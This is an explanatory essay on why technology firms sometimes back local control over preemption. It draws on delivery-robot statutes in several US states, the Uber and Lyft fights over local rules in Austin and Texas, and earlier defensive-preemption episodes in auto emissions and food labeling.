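# Why technology firms sometimes lobby for local regulation instead of preemption

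## Who makes the rules for a new technology, and what preemption does

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides or forbids the rules of a lower one. In the United States, Congress can preempt the states, and a state legislature can preempt its cities and counties. Technology firms usually favor preemption because most of them sell the same product in many places and would rather follow one rule than dozens. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) quotes the lawyer Alan Untereiner, who warned that without preemption national businesses face "complicated, overlapping, and sometimes even conflicting legal regimes." Firms make the same complaint about city rules, and according to Diller's *Intrastate Preemption*, business and industry groups are the litigants who most often invoke state law to block local policies that would raise their costs.

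Some technology firms have asked legislatures to leave power with cities or states, or have backed bills that do so. The State of Wisconsin's *Legislative Efforts* (2017), a public record of lobbying, lists Starship Technologies, which makes small robots that carry goods along sidewalks, as a supporter of that year's bill on "personal delivery devices," the legal name for such robots. The bill allowed the robots on sidewalks across the state but let any city ban them. Ride-hailing companies, developers of driverless cars and, more recently, AI companies have also had to choose which level of government to support. A firm that spends money on a law like Wisconsin's helps give cities the power to ban its product, which the usual account of business lobbying does not explain.

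### The three levels

The federal government can legislate only within the powers the Constitution gives it. The states hold a general power to protect health, safety and welfare, called the police power. Local governments sit below the states, and Diller counted 15,000 municipalities, 3,000 counties and 35,000 special-purpose districts.

The Constitution does not mention cities, so a city has whatever powers its state allows. The National League of Cities, in *Cities 101 Delegation of Power*, traces the narrow version of this principle to two decisions by Judge John F. Dillon of Iowa in 1868. Under Dillon's Rule, a city may do only what the state has expressly authorized, what that authority fairly implies, and what is indispensable to the city's purposes. Any reasonable doubt about whether a city has a power counts against the city. The US Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1907. The rule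 forced local officials to go to the legislature for almost everything, and in the early 1900s many states loosened it by adopting "home rule," which gives cities broader authority in specific fields. Home rule is still a grant from the state, and courts keep reinterpreting its limits.

A single state statute can therefore change the rules for a company in every city in the state at once. In *The Challenge of the New Preemption*, Briffault (2018) drew on home rule to argue that courts should strike down the more extreme uses of preemption. He also asked whether arguments about federalism and localism are merely means to other policy ends. He was asking about conservatives and progressives, but the question applies at least as well to companies.

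### How a higher law displaces a lower one

Federal law prevails over state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land." Sometimes Congress expressly overrides state law in a statute, which is called express preemption. In other cases, courts infer preemption from the statute's structure and purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, they do so when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate, as in nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. They also do so when a state rule conflicts with federal law, either because nobody can comply with both or because the state rule obstructs Congress's goals.

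Court rulings on preemption can be hard to predict. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers, and has sometimes ignored that presumption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it held that federal rules on automobile safety displaced state injury claims that the statute's own preemption clause did not expressly cover. Congress can protect some state laws with a savings clause, a provision that limits a statute's preemptive effect. The effect of such a clause depends greatly on its exact words (Duke University 2022), so lobbyists have good reason to fight over its wording.

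A preemptive law can set a floor or a ceiling. A floor lets lower governments be stricter than the higher law but not laxer. Under the federal Clean Water Act, for example, states may adopt water standards more protective than the federal ones, and they have done so, according to ChangeLab Solutions, a group that advises on public health law. A ceiling prevents lower governments from being stricter. Virginia has imposed one on its cities for delivery robots. FindLaw's *Virginia Code Title 46.2. Motor Vehicles § 46.2-904* generally bars cities from making their own rules on the robots' design, cargo, licensing, taxation or insurance.

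Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argued that regulatory floors and ceilings differ more than they seem to. A floor lets other governments add to a rule, so they can make up for its weaknesses if it turns out badly or goes out of date. A ceiling leaves the whole decision to one institution at one time, and nobody else can correct that institution's mistakes. Buzbee acknowledges that defenders of free markets want the certainty a ceiling provides, because it lets manufacturers plan. A firm that wants the same rule everywhere needs a ceiling, because under a floor every state or city can still add its own requirements.

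### Degrees of local power

Shivakumar observed in *State and Local Governments Should Support Responsible Deployment of Sidewalk Delivery Robots* that federal law does not address delivery robots on public sidewalks. States and cities have therefore contested who regulates them. The statutes are more varied than the choice people often describe between preemption and local control, which leaves power with the lower level of government.

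At one end of the scale, cities have full power to make the rules. San Francisco required a permit for each robot being tested, capped the permits at nine citywide, and required a human operator to be present at all times. Shivakumar thought the operator requirement made citywide service impractical.

At the next step, a city cannot exclude the robots but can set conditions of time, place and manner, such as their operating hours, which sidewalks they use or how fast they travel. Louisiana moved roughly to this position on May 29, 2026. Its cities had been able to prohibit robots in the interest of public safety, and the Louisiana Legislature (2026) replaced that power with a power to regulate them, provided that local rules are not inconsistent with state law. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Local authority regulation* (2026), only airport authorities can still ban them. Courts may have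 to settle how much room "not inconsistent" leaves to a city.

Other states have done the reverse and let cities ban robots but not regulate them. The Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2017), an official memo on the act that Starship supported, explains that robots may use sidewalks and crosswalks unless a local ordinance or a state transportation rule prohibits them. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Local regulation* (2020) lets a local government prohibit robots if it finds this necessary for safety, but not impose milder restrictions. A 2020 Virginia bill, SB 758, went further and, as introduced, would have given cities no say at all.

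A city with Louisiana's powers cannot ban a robot firm, but fifty such cities could write fifty sets of conditions. Where cities can only ban, the firm follows one set of rules but may be kept out of some cities. Which arrangement a firm prefers depends on whether it worries more about being banned or about having to follow many different rules.

### A bill that let cities ban but not regulate

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to personal delivery devices* (2021), which Representative Danielle Gregoire filed as House bill 3482, shows how a legislature can separate the power to ban a technology from the power to regulate it. The bill would have allowed delivery robots of up to 550 pounds, not counting cargo, to travel at up to 10 miles per hour on sidewalks, crosswalks and some road shoulders throughout the state. Section 7(a) would have let local authorities prohibit the robots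 on all public rights of way or on certain sidewalks, crosswalks and roadways. Apart from such prohibitions, section 7(b) would have barred them from regulating the robots in any manner inconsistent with the act, including through extra taxes, fees and licenses, added requirements on operation or equipment, limits on cargo, and restrictions on "the hours or zones of operation."

Suppose a city council under this bill worried about robots on a crowded shopping street. It could ban them from that street or from the whole city, but it could not limit them to 5 miles per hour, ban them only at lunchtime, or charge the operator for a permit. It could fine-tune its rules only by location, prohibiting robots on some sidewalks and allowing them on others. An operator could have used the same machine and the same paperwork in every city that admitted robots.

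The bill never became law. The Massachusetts Legislature held a hearing on it in October 2021. In September 2022, the Legislature attached it to a study order, which usually ends a bill's progress for the session. It came back in the next session as Bill H.3331, with section 7 unchanged.

Shivakumar warned that the laws in Virginia and Wisconsin might backfire and lead local governments to ban the robots "if they do not believe they have another option." A council that hears complaints about blocked sidewalks would often be content to cap the number of robots or lower their speed limit. If the state has removed those options, the council can only ban the robots or do nothing.

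Starship began delivering meals on the University of Wisconsin campus in Madison in the fall of 2019, with about 30 robots and an informal understanding with the city about which sidewalks they would use. In February 2020 a city transportation board unanimously backed an ordinance to prohibit delivery robots on city sidewalks. The Daily Cardinal's *Proposed city ordinance will confine food delivery robots to the UW-Madison campus* (2020) reports that the vote was a recommendation to the city's Common Council. Amber McReynolds, an assistant city attorney, had no complaint about Starship, but she said that without an ordinance "any company can come tomorrow and operate anywhere in the city," according to The Badger Herald's *City passes ordinance prohibiting delivery robots operation, UW Starship robots exception* (2020).

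The city used a ban because that was the power it had, as Shivakumar predicted. But the ordinance also had exceptions. The mayor had replaced a citywide ban with a version that spared the campus area, and the city traffic engineer could approve robots elsewhere if their operation was not "contrary to public interest." The university's housing director spoke in favor. By combining a ban with exceptions, Madison was building something close to the permit system that the state had not given it. Robots already in service would keep running, but the next company would have to ask for approval. One city is thin evidence, but it suggests that the power to ban is more useful to a city, and gives a firm less certainty, than the text of the statute implies.

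### Telling support from surrender

A company linked to a bill with a local-control clause may not have wanted the clause. Some firms ask for local control, by putting the clause into the draft or arguing for it, and only these firms fully raise the question of why a company would prefer local rules to preemption. A firm may instead accept local control as a concession after seeking a bill without it. It may oppose a particular preemption bill because it finds the statewide or national rule too strict, but be willing to support a more lenient one. Or it may stay silent, which reveals little by itself, since the firm may be indifferent or a trade association may be speaking for it.

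Successive drafts of a bill are probably the best evidence of what its proponents conceded. As introduced, Virginia's SB 758 removed all local power to regulate or prohibit robots. *Local authority to regulate or prohibit delivery robots on sidewalks and streets*, by the state's association of counties (VACo), describes how the association then worked with the sponsor and the bill's proponents to restore some of that power. The proponents clearly made a concession, since the revised bill again let cities and counties prohibit robots on designated sidewalks and set safety requirements for them on some roadsides. It cleared its Senate committee 15 to 0.

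Tennessee went through a similar sequence in 2026. Its existing law let a city prohibit robots for public safety, and Knoxville had been considering the milder step of allowing them only in certain areas, according to Tennessee Town & City. A new bill would have replaced the power to prohibit with a power to regulate, according to the summary in LegiList's *SB 1625* (2026). The act that passed in March lets local governments do either if they find it necessary for public safety and consistent with state law, according to CTAS's *2026 Index of Acts* (2026). Someone had restored the power to prohibit, but the two texts don't show who insisted on it.

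Testimony shows that a firm supports a bill, but seldom which clauses it wanted. The delivery company DoorDash sent its director of public policy development, Brent Westcott, to speak for the Tennessee bill. According to the Memphis Flyer, he talked about demand for deliveries, the safety of the company's robot and its commitment to working with state and local governments. None of that amounts to a request that cities keep a veto. The bill DoorDash supported began without one, so the company more likely accepted the veto as a concession than asked for it.

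Lobbying records have the same weakness. In Wisconsin, Starship reported 54 of the 59 hours that all registered groups spent on the 2017 robot bill, and the Bicycle Federation of Wisconsin reported the other five. The register lists Starship's position on the bill as a whole, which was "For." Farber (2017), in *This State Just Became the Third in the U.S. to Allow Delivery Robots*, adds that the company helped get the proposal introduced. Richmond (2017), in *Lawmakers Push Bill Authorizing Robot Deliveries*, reported that the power to ban was already in the bill by its Senate hearing in April. Starship may have offered it from the start to disarm opponents, or the sponsors may have demanded it before filing the bill. The register doesn't show which happened, but the earliest drafts and the letters sent with them could.

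The Iowa Legislature's *Iowa Code 2023, Section 321O.7* (2023), which dates from 2021, forbids cities to impose "additional taxes, fees, assessments, surcharges, licenses, registrations, or certifications" on robots, and the Massachusetts bill has the same list in the same order. Two legislatures are unlikely to have written that list independently, so they probably used a common draft, though the match does not show who wrote it. If a firm did, and included the power to ban, then it offered that power before any city had objected, rather than conceding it in a late-night negotiation.

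Public statements deserve the least weight as evidence because they are easy to make, unless the firm risks something by making them, as when it contradicts its own trade association. A firm's opposition to a single bill needs to be compared with its position on other bills. If it fights a strict statewide rule and later supports a lenient one, it cared about the content of the rule, not about keeping power local.

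Four explanations could account for why some firms support local control. The simplest is that they want one rule everywhere and accept local control only as second best. They may also accept it to get permission earlier, because legislators will allow an unfamiliar machine sooner if cities can still refuse it. Firms may use lower-level rules against rivals, who find those rules more expensive to meet. Or they may lobby where they have the most influence, and defend the authority of whichever government is most likely to give them what they want.

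## The view that firms want one rule and accept local control only as second best

The simplest explanation is that a technology firm that supports local control would prefer one rule for the whole state or country but cannot get it yet. It accepts whatever the legislature will pass, sells where it can, and returns to lobby for preemption once it has customers and money. If so, its support for local control should fade as it grows.

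The economic case for this view is strong because each separate set of local rules costs a firm money before it earns anything there. Lawyers have to read the rules, engineers may have to change the product, and someone has to file the permits and reports. These costs depend little on the number of customers, so a small city with its own rules may not be worth serving, and complying with many such cities' rules can cost more than complying with a single strict rule.

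Network effects give firms another reason to want one rule. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft match drivers and passengers by app, and their service improves as it grows because more drivers mean shorter waits, which attract more passengers, who attract more drivers. These networks cross city limits. *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (Texas A&M Transportation Institute, 2017) gives the example of a driver who wants to pick up passengers in both San Antonio and Austin and has to satisfy both cities. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews how Congress treated earlier technologies for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It argues that central rules work best in markets with large economies of scale, especially where a fragmented network loses value for everyone, while local rules work best where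 markets differ from place to place.

A hostile city can also affect a company's business elsewhere, because officials in other cities watch which rules the company accepts. Once it has accepted a rule in one city, it can't easily tell the next that the rule is unworkable. It may therefore spend more fighting one city than it could earn there.

### Entry first, rules later

Cities had regulated taxis for decades when Uber and Lyft arrived in the early 2010s. The companies argued that they were technology firms, not taxi companies, and began operating. *Uber Politics* (Rosebrook, 2019) describes what happened in Atlanta. The city was already rewriting its taxi rules when Uber arrived in mid-2012, but the committee in charge did not discuss ride-hailing. Uber built up its customer base while taxi drivers complained to the police and prepared a lawsuit. By the time Georgia passed a statewide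 law in 2015, Atlanta had adopted no new taxi rules and no rules for ride-hailing.

Elsewhere, more than 100 municipal governments banned or suspended ride-hailing (Wen, 2024, *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy*). In Philadelphia, officials of the parking authority, which regulates taxis there, ordered rides through Uber's app, then ticketed the drivers and impounded their cars. Uber promised to cover the costs and began blocking ride requests from people and internet addresses it associated with the authority (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018, *Uber State Interference*). Ten months later, Uber had more than 12,000 drivers in the city but still no permission to operate. Pennsylvania's utility commission sought $11.3 million from the company for over 120,000 violations, then settled for $3.5 million in 2017.

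However, *Uber Über Regulation?*, a study of the 40 largest American cities, found that regulators approved ride-hailing in 31 of them and seemed to prefer the newcomers to the taxi companies. The ride-hailing companies had trouble with a minority of large cities and with the terms that some of the others attached to approval.

State legislatures offered a way around both. In 2014 Colorado became the first state to authorize ride-hailing under a law that preempted city and county rules, according to Mobility Lab. That December the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates draft laws among state legislators, issued a model bill. Wen writes that Uber and Lyft joined ALEC and drafted the bill. Borkholder and colleagues report that the two companies publicly renounced membership that year, though a trade association to which Lyft belonged kept close ties to ALEC. Whether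 or not the companies drafted the bill, their lobbyists promoted similar language in one state after another.

By 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states. Borkholder and colleagues wrote for two groups that campaign for workers' rights, and their tone is hostile, but they drew on lobbying disclosures and emails between legislators and the companies. Those emails indicate that Uber wrote or co-wrote the original bills in Ohio and Oregon. In Florida, a senator's staff sent the company a draft they called "our Uber language."

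### Austin and House Bill 100

Uber and Lyft lost their best-known city fight, in Austin, and then won it in the state legislature. Lyft and UberX, Uber's service with ordinary drivers in their own cars, began operating illegally in Austin in the first half of 2014. The city council legalized them that fall under temporary rules while it worked on permanent ones. Uber aimed its campaign at Ann Kitchen, who chaired the council's mobility committee, and added a "Kitchen" option to its app that offered customers a horse and buggy. The council still passed an ordinance in December 2015 that required fingerprint-based background checks, restricted surge pricing and limited drivers to 12 hours on the app in any 24.

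Uber and Lyft wrote a replacement ordinance, which went to the voters as Proposition 1. They spent $8.6 million promoting it, according to Borkholder and colleagues, while the main opposition group spent about $125,000, according to the Austin Monitor (2016). On May 7, 2016, voters rejected it by 48,673 to 38,539, or 55.8 percent to 44.2 percent (Community Impact, 2016). The companies spent about $223 for each vote they won. They stopped serving the city two days after the vote.

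Huey Rey Fischer, who worked on the companies' campaign, told the Texas Tribune (2016) that the money spent on it "would have easily paid" for the fingerprint checks. He said the main problem was that too few drivers would sign up to meet demand. He pointed to Houston, which also required fingerprints. Lyft had left that city in 2014, and Uber had stayed but, he told the San Antonio Report, could not find enough drivers, so prices and waiting times were "going through the roof." Many people drive for only a few hours a week, and an extra appointment may be enough to put them off. If so, the rule hurt the companies mainly by shrinking their networks, which harms a ride-hailing firm much more than paperwork does.

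David Butts, a consultant who helped run the opposing campaign, thought Uber had decided to make an example of Austin for the rest of the country, Quartz reported in *Uber and Lyft have finally lost a game of political hardball*. Butts was an opponent guessing at a motive, but the spending makes more sense if the companies were worried about other cities too. Uber was still operating in Houston under the same kind of rule, though, so Austin could not have set the first such precedent even in Texas.

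The companies then turned to the state. Uber alone had 26 lobbyists working on House Bill 100 in 2017 and spent between $820,000 and $1.6 million. More than two-thirds of each chamber voted for the bill, so it took effect as soon as Governor Greg Abbott signed it on May 29. Both companies resumed service in Austin that day. They had objected to an unrelated amendment that defined "sex" as "the physical condition of being male or female," the Texas Tribune reported, but they kept supporting the bill, evidently willing to accept some embarrassment to get the rest of it.

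The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100* made the regulation of ride-hailing "an exclusive power and function of this state." Cities may not tax the companies, license them, set their rates or impose operating requirements, though airports and cruise terminals may still charge fees and make some rules. The act displaced ordinances in 20 Texas cities. It requires annual background checks that use databases instead of fingerprints. It also makes drivers independent contractors "for all purposes" if they agree in writing and the company lets them choose their hours and territory and work for others.

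The companies won a single rule, a weaker rule and a favorable answer on employment in one vote, so it is hard to tell how much they cared about each. Abbott argued for both a single rule and a weaker one. His office complained of a "patchwork quilt of compliance complexities" in its press release *Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies* (2017), and at the signing he called Austin's rules "heavy-handed," according to the radio station KUT.

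Borkholder and colleagues doubt that the patchwork was the real complaint. They find that complaint odd coming from a company whose software can reportedly adjust prices in a neighborhood every three minutes. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute, which is more neutral, also thought it unclear whether local rules had significantly slowed the industry's growth. Austin still had ride-hailing while the companies were away, because several start-ups had moved in and complied with the fingerprint rule. One of them, RideAustin, gave 59,000 rides in the week before the companies returned. In the week beginning June 4 it gave 22,000, according to the Texas Tribune.

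### How many states preempted their cities

In May 2017 the Texas A&M Transportation Institute counted 37 states that had preempted some or all local authority over ride-hailing. By January 2018 Borkholder and colleagues counted 41. Rosebrook found that every state except Oregon had a ride-hailing law by the end of 2018, and that these laws largely eliminated local authority.

Later counts are not always higher, because sources define preemption differently. The Economic Policy Institute's *Gig Economy*, a table from about 2022, lists 38 states. It includes Hawaii and South Dakota, which bar local rules only on insurance, and Illinois, whose law sets minimum standards and lets Chicago adopt stricter ones. It omits Pennsylvania and Vermont, whose laws Mobility Lab treats as preemptive with exceptions for large cities. "About 40 states by early 2018" is a fair summary, as long as it isn't taken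 to mean that all of those states have laws like Texas's.

The exceptions mostly protect big cities. Vermont temporarily exempted Burlington, while New York, Pennsylvania, Maryland and Nevada made special arrangements for their largest markets. New York City kept its own regulator. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio dropped a plan to cap the number of Uber cars after the company campaigned against it, but the city council imposed a cap in August 2018, and Uber and Lyft stayed. New York was the other large city where Uber operated under a fingerprint rule. When a firm says it cannot accept a strict local rule, it may mean that it cannot accept one in a city of Austin's size.

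### What the companies have paid for a single rule

In later fights the companies offered concessions in return for preemption. Uber, Lyft and other app companies put Proposition 22 before California's voters in 2020, and it passed. It treated drivers as independent contractors but promised them minimum earnings, healthcare subsidies and vehicle insurance, and it restricted local regulation of their work. The measure's stated reason for that restriction was the "cross-jurisdictional nature" of the services, according to the text quoted in Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments*.

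In 2022, Washington also took most regulation of ride-hailing companies away from cities, four years after Borkholder and colleagues had cited it as a state that avoided preemption. The law, House Bill 2076, set statewide minimum pay per mile and per minute for drivers, gave them paid sick leave and workers' compensation, and wrote Seattle's higher pay rates into state law. Uber and Lyft supported the bill, and so did the Teamsters local that represented many of the drivers.

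In March 2024 Minneapolis adopted minimum driver pay of $1.40 per mile and 51 cents per minute, and Uber and Lyft said they would leave. In May the Minnesota legislature set a statewide minimum of $1.28 per mile and 31 cents per minute and barred cities from setting their own, and the companies stayed. For a trip of 10 miles and 20 minutes, a driver's minimum pay was $19.00 under the state law, compared with $24.20 under the city's.

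Minnesota is weak evidence that the companies value uniformity for its own sake, because the single rule was also cheaper than the local rule it replaced. Washington is better evidence, because most of the state had no pay standard before 2022, so the companies agreed to higher costs in most places in exchange for an end to local rulemaking. But they may have agreed in order to avoid having to treat drivers as employees. Borkholder and colleagues cite estimates that doing so would add 30 percent to the companies' operating expenses, and the Washington bargain improved drivers' conditions without making them employees.

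Since September 1, 2025, the Texas Legislature's *Occupations Code, Chapter 2402* has also given the state exclusive control over companies that deliver food and goods by app, and the chapter now covers driverless ride services. A single rule is most valuable to a firm that already knows what its product will be. The 2017 act had required every car to have four doors, so the legislature had to write an exception for driverless ones. The R Street Institute (2018), a think tank that favors free markets, had warned of this kind of problem, arguing that statewide laws had "calcified" the ride-hailing business by regulating it as it then worked.

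### How the laws passed

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) examines Uber's politics in cities, state legislatures and courts. It finds that Uber successfully disregarded the existing taxi rules, and that lawmakers then wrote separate rules for Uber instead of deregulating the taxi trade. Two businesses doing similar work therefore came under different rules. The paper calls this outcome "challenger capture" because the newcomer largely got its way over the established industry. Passengers and drivers had little independent power. Uber frequently mobilized them to lobby for terms it found acceptable, and drivers gained less from this than passengers did. On this account, Uber wanted above all to escape the taxi rules, and one rule per state was partly a means of doing so.

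To test how closely legislators followed the companies' model bill, Wen compared it with the 86 ride-hailing laws that 49 states had passed and scored each law from 0 to 1 for similarity of meaning. The average score was 0.68. States where the companies hired more lobbyists passed laws closer to the model, but the size of the effect depended on what else legislators heard. Wen estimated that raising the number of lobbyists from the average to two standard deviations above it increased similarity by 294 percent where the legislature held no public hearing and by 9 percent where it held one. Well-paid legislators with large staffs copied less, as did those in states with heavy press coverage. Lobbyists for the taxi companies made only a small difference.

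The order of the percentages is probably more reliable than their size. A score cannot exceed 1, so a rise of 294 percent must start from about 0.25 or less, far below the average for laws that passed. Wen also measured copied text in general, so a state could score high by copying the insurance clauses while leaving its cities their powers. To correct for states choosing whether to legislate, Wen assumed that home rule affected that choice but not the wording of the law. This is doubtful for a model bill that includes a clause on which level of government regulates.

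Still, Borkholder and colleagues point out that state legislators knew less about taxis than city officials did and heard less from disability groups, taxi firms and drivers. A company might therefore prefer state regulation even if all its cities had identical rules.

Rosebrook's dissertation raises a different difficulty by comparing ride-hailing with short-term home rentals. Over half the states had passed nearly identical ride-hailing laws within 18 months of the first one, and only eight had not acted after 36 months. On home rentals, only 22 states had legislated by the end of 2018, and they mostly left the regulation to cities. Airbnb, like Uber, is a global network that faces different rules in each city, so an interest in uniformity cannot account for the contrast. Part of the reason may be that Uber lobbied states from the beginning, while Airbnb was more selective. Rosebrook puts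 more weight on what she calls functional fit. States already regulated insurance, the main subject of the ride-hailing bills, while cities already regulated land use.

Her statistical models found no strong evidence that states' politics, institutions or general tendency to preempt explained which of them acted. A second study, Rosebrook (2019), in *Who Governs What?*, added data on local ride-hailing rules. It found that states preempted when the companies lobbied them, particularly in the year after a city had restricted the service, and not simply because ride-hailing had arrived.

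### Defensive preemption

That timing fits the older theory of defensive preemption, in which an industry asks for a higher-level law once lower governments have begun to pass unwelcome or conflicting ones. E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian set out the classic case in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), to explain why Congress passed environmental laws before environmentalists were well organized nationally. Part of their explanation was that car makers came to prefer a federal standard to the prospect of many different and ever stricter state ones.

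In Fu and Phillips-Robins's account, California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, over the industry's opposition. The car makers then argued that California was a special case and that neither Congress nor any other state needed to follow it. When New York, Pennsylvania and others began to consider their own rules a few years later, the industry called for a national standard. Congress authorized federal emissions rules in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, but let California seek a waiver. The industry found that it could accept two standards but not more.

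For a few years, the car makers in effect defended local control because they disliked California's rules and wanted to keep them from spreading. They argued that local conditions differ, which worked until other states stopped believing it. The episode suggests that an industry would most like no rule at all, then a strict rule confined to one place, then a single national rule, and last a different rule everywhere. Its public position on federalism depends on which of these outcomes it can still get.

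J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman applied the theory to climate change in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007). States had begun to regulate greenhouse gases while Congress had not, and DeShazo and Freeman expected the state laws to increase industry's demand for federal ones.

Food companies behaved much as the car makers had. In the late 1980s, when many states were considering bills on nutrition labels, they began lobbying Congress to preempt state labeling laws. Congress agreed, but it wrote tough rules and let the states enforce them. A single state's law can prompt a push for preemption if other states seem likely to follow. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. No other state had such a law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed versions that would take effect if enough states joined them, and about half the states had proposals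 pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that overrode it.

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from such cases that Congress seldom preempts state law without putting a federal rule in its place, and rarely takes over an entire policy area. A deal is most likely when the industry fears a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one, and when legislators who want regulation can accept the federal version. The best time for a deal is after state laws have begun to conflict but before they have become entrenched. An industry that asks too early finds Congress uninterested, and may have reason to speak well of the states in the meantime. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins applied the same reasoning to AI and found that the case for a federal rule was strongest for the development of large models, which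 has high fixed costs and a national market. They thought state laws on that subject might come into serious conflict but had not yet done so.

### Firms that the explanation does not fit

All of this describes industries that already had customers, money and a settled product. The explanation fits less well when a firm writes local power into its own first bill. If the firm saw local control as a concession, it should have held it back until somebody asked for it. Starship may have included cities' power to ban its robots in Wisconsin's 2017 bill from the start. If so, it volunteered a power that Uber spent years and millions of dollars trying to take from cities.

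Part of the explanation could still be right. Wisconsin's cities could ban the robots but not regulate them, so Starship had one set of rules to follow and risked losing only some of its territory. A young company with a few dozen robots could not have served most of Wisconsin anyway, so a ban in a city it would not reach for years would do it little harm. On this reading, Starship did want one rule and gave up protection from local bans, the part of preemption it needed least.

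That means a firm loses little by including the clause, but it does not explain why a firm would offer it unasked. Young firms also may not share older firms' preference for uniform rules. The Kauffman Foundation's *State Preemption*, an advocacy paper on entrepreneurship, argues that preemption often protects established businesses and that varied local rules give founders more choice about where to start. But the foundation listed evidence of preemption's effect on local economies as something its campaign still needed, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

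The more important difference may be political strength. By the time Uber and Lyft asked legislatures to overrule cities, they could threaten to withdraw a service that many voters used every week. A company whose robots hardly anyone had seen could not make that threat, so it had to give legislators another reason to agree.

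## The view that local control is the price of early permission

On this view, a young firm accepts local control in exchange for early legal permission. It needs a statute because the law does not yet recognize its product. It can assure legislators that if the product causes trouble, any city that dislikes it can restrict it or keep it out. Cities and their associations are likely to be the firm's best-organized opponents, and they have much less to object to if they keep their own powers. The firm gives up little while it operates in only a few places.

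If the view is right, bills that leave cities their powers should pass more easily than bills that don't, and firms should try to remove those powers once they operate in many places. Delivery robots are a good test because one small company, Starship, was involved in at least four of the first eight state laws, and much larger companies arrived a few years later.

### Why a sidewalk robot needs a statute

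Uber could begin without a new law because its drivers used ordinary cars, which already had license plates and were allowed on the road. A delivery robot on a sidewalk is easy to spot, and the law may treat it as a vehicle in a place reserved for pedestrians. Wisconsin's criminal code defined a vehicle as "any self-propelled device for moving persons or property," so the state's 2017 act excluded delivery robots from the term. Virginia also excluded them from its definition of a vehicle and exempted them from its rules for motor carriers. *Houses passes bill that would allow personal delivery robots access to Utah* (Harris, 2018) reports that Utah prohibited the robots on sidewalks until it changed its law. A typical first law therefore defines the robot, separates it from vehicles, allows it on sidewalks and crosswalks, and gives it a pedestrian's duties and often a pedestrian's rights.

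Permission from a single city may not be enough. Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, authorized robots on public property in 2014, and three years later nobody there had used one. Nick Smoot, who founded a local technology group, said companies were waiting for a state law (Blitz, 2017, *Robot delivery gets green light*). Companies may also not have had a robot ready, since Starship was founded only in 2014.

Starship gave another reason for seeking laws first. In March 2021 its head of business development, Ryan Tuohy, said the company did not want "to create a precedent that you just show up and start operating," as quoted in Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. Ride-hailing companies had entered cities that way, and scooter-rental companies later did the same. Tuohy also said that Starship did business in the ten states and the District of Columbia that had laws explicitly allowing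 the robots.

The company was not quite that strict, since the same article mentions its grocery deliveries in Modesto, California. *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* (Kovacic, Marvin and While, 2024) found that California's cities have made their own rules, with some prohibiting robots, some permitting them and some working with the companies. Starship also tested robots at the University of Pittsburgh before Pennsylvania's law took effect. A willing city or campus was evidently enough to get started, and the company needed a statute mainly to expand without negotiating from scratch in each new place.

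### Idaho in 2017

Idaho's record comes closest to showing a company accepting local control in return for early permission. Starship requested the bill, according to Government Technology's *Idaho House Panel Approves Bill Allowing Personal Robots on Sidewalks* (2017). Its lobbyist, David Catania, spent much of the House committee hearing on safety. He said that people monitored the robots at all times and that the robots had interacted with humans more than three million times without an incident.

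Representative Sage Dixon asked how the robots had worked out in Redwood City, California, where Starship was running a trial, and whether legislators would return a year later to find "hundreds of these little guys" on Boise's sidewalks. The company replied that it planned a much more modest start, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Bill allowing robots to travel on Idaho sidewalks wins House committee approval*. A city that ended up with too many robots could limit them, ban them, or restrict their hours and areas. The bill's supporters could therefore address Dixon's concern about numbers without accepting a statewide cap, which would have bound the company in every city.

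Dixon voted for the bill on the House floor, as did Melissa Wintrow, the only member who had opposed it in committee. According to the legislature's record, the House passed it 65 to 3 and the Senate 34 to 0, and the governor signed it on March 24, about a month after its introduction.

The promise made at the hearing went further than the text of Idaho's 2017 statute. The statute authorized robots on sidewalks and crosswalks "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary," but did not restrict local governments "from otherwise adopting regulations for the safe operation" of robots. It did not mention bans, so a company facing a citywide ban could have argued that excluding every robot is not a regulation for operating them safely. Starship may have conceded somewhat less local control than the legislators thought.

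Idaho is also the most likely case of a firm offering local control before anyone demanded it, because Starship asked for the bill and the local clause covered only robots. A legislator could still have insisted on the clause during drafting. The bill drew only three opposing votes in both chambers, so it might well have passed without the clause.

### Clauses borrowed from skateboards and Segways

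Virginia and Wisconsin also left power with their cities in 2017, but the wording of their laws suggests a duller origin than a bargain.

Virginia was the first state to pass a law on delivery robots. Two legislators, Ron Villanueva and Bill DeSteph, drafted it with Starship, and Amazon reportedly sent the governor letters of support, according to SiliconANGLE's *Virginia becomes the first state to allow delivery robots to use sidewalks* (2017). Villanueva recalled that his colleagues were mostly curious and offered little resistance. SiliconANGLE reported that municipalities could impose their own restrictions on the robots or refuse them.

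As enacted, the Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; operation on sidewalks and shared-use paths* (2017) gave local governments less than that. A local government could prohibit robots "on designated sidewalks or crosswalks," where it had to post signs, and could fine violators at most $50. The legislature had added robots to an existing section on roller skates, skateboards and bicycles, which dates back to 1981 according to the Code of Virginia's *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths*.

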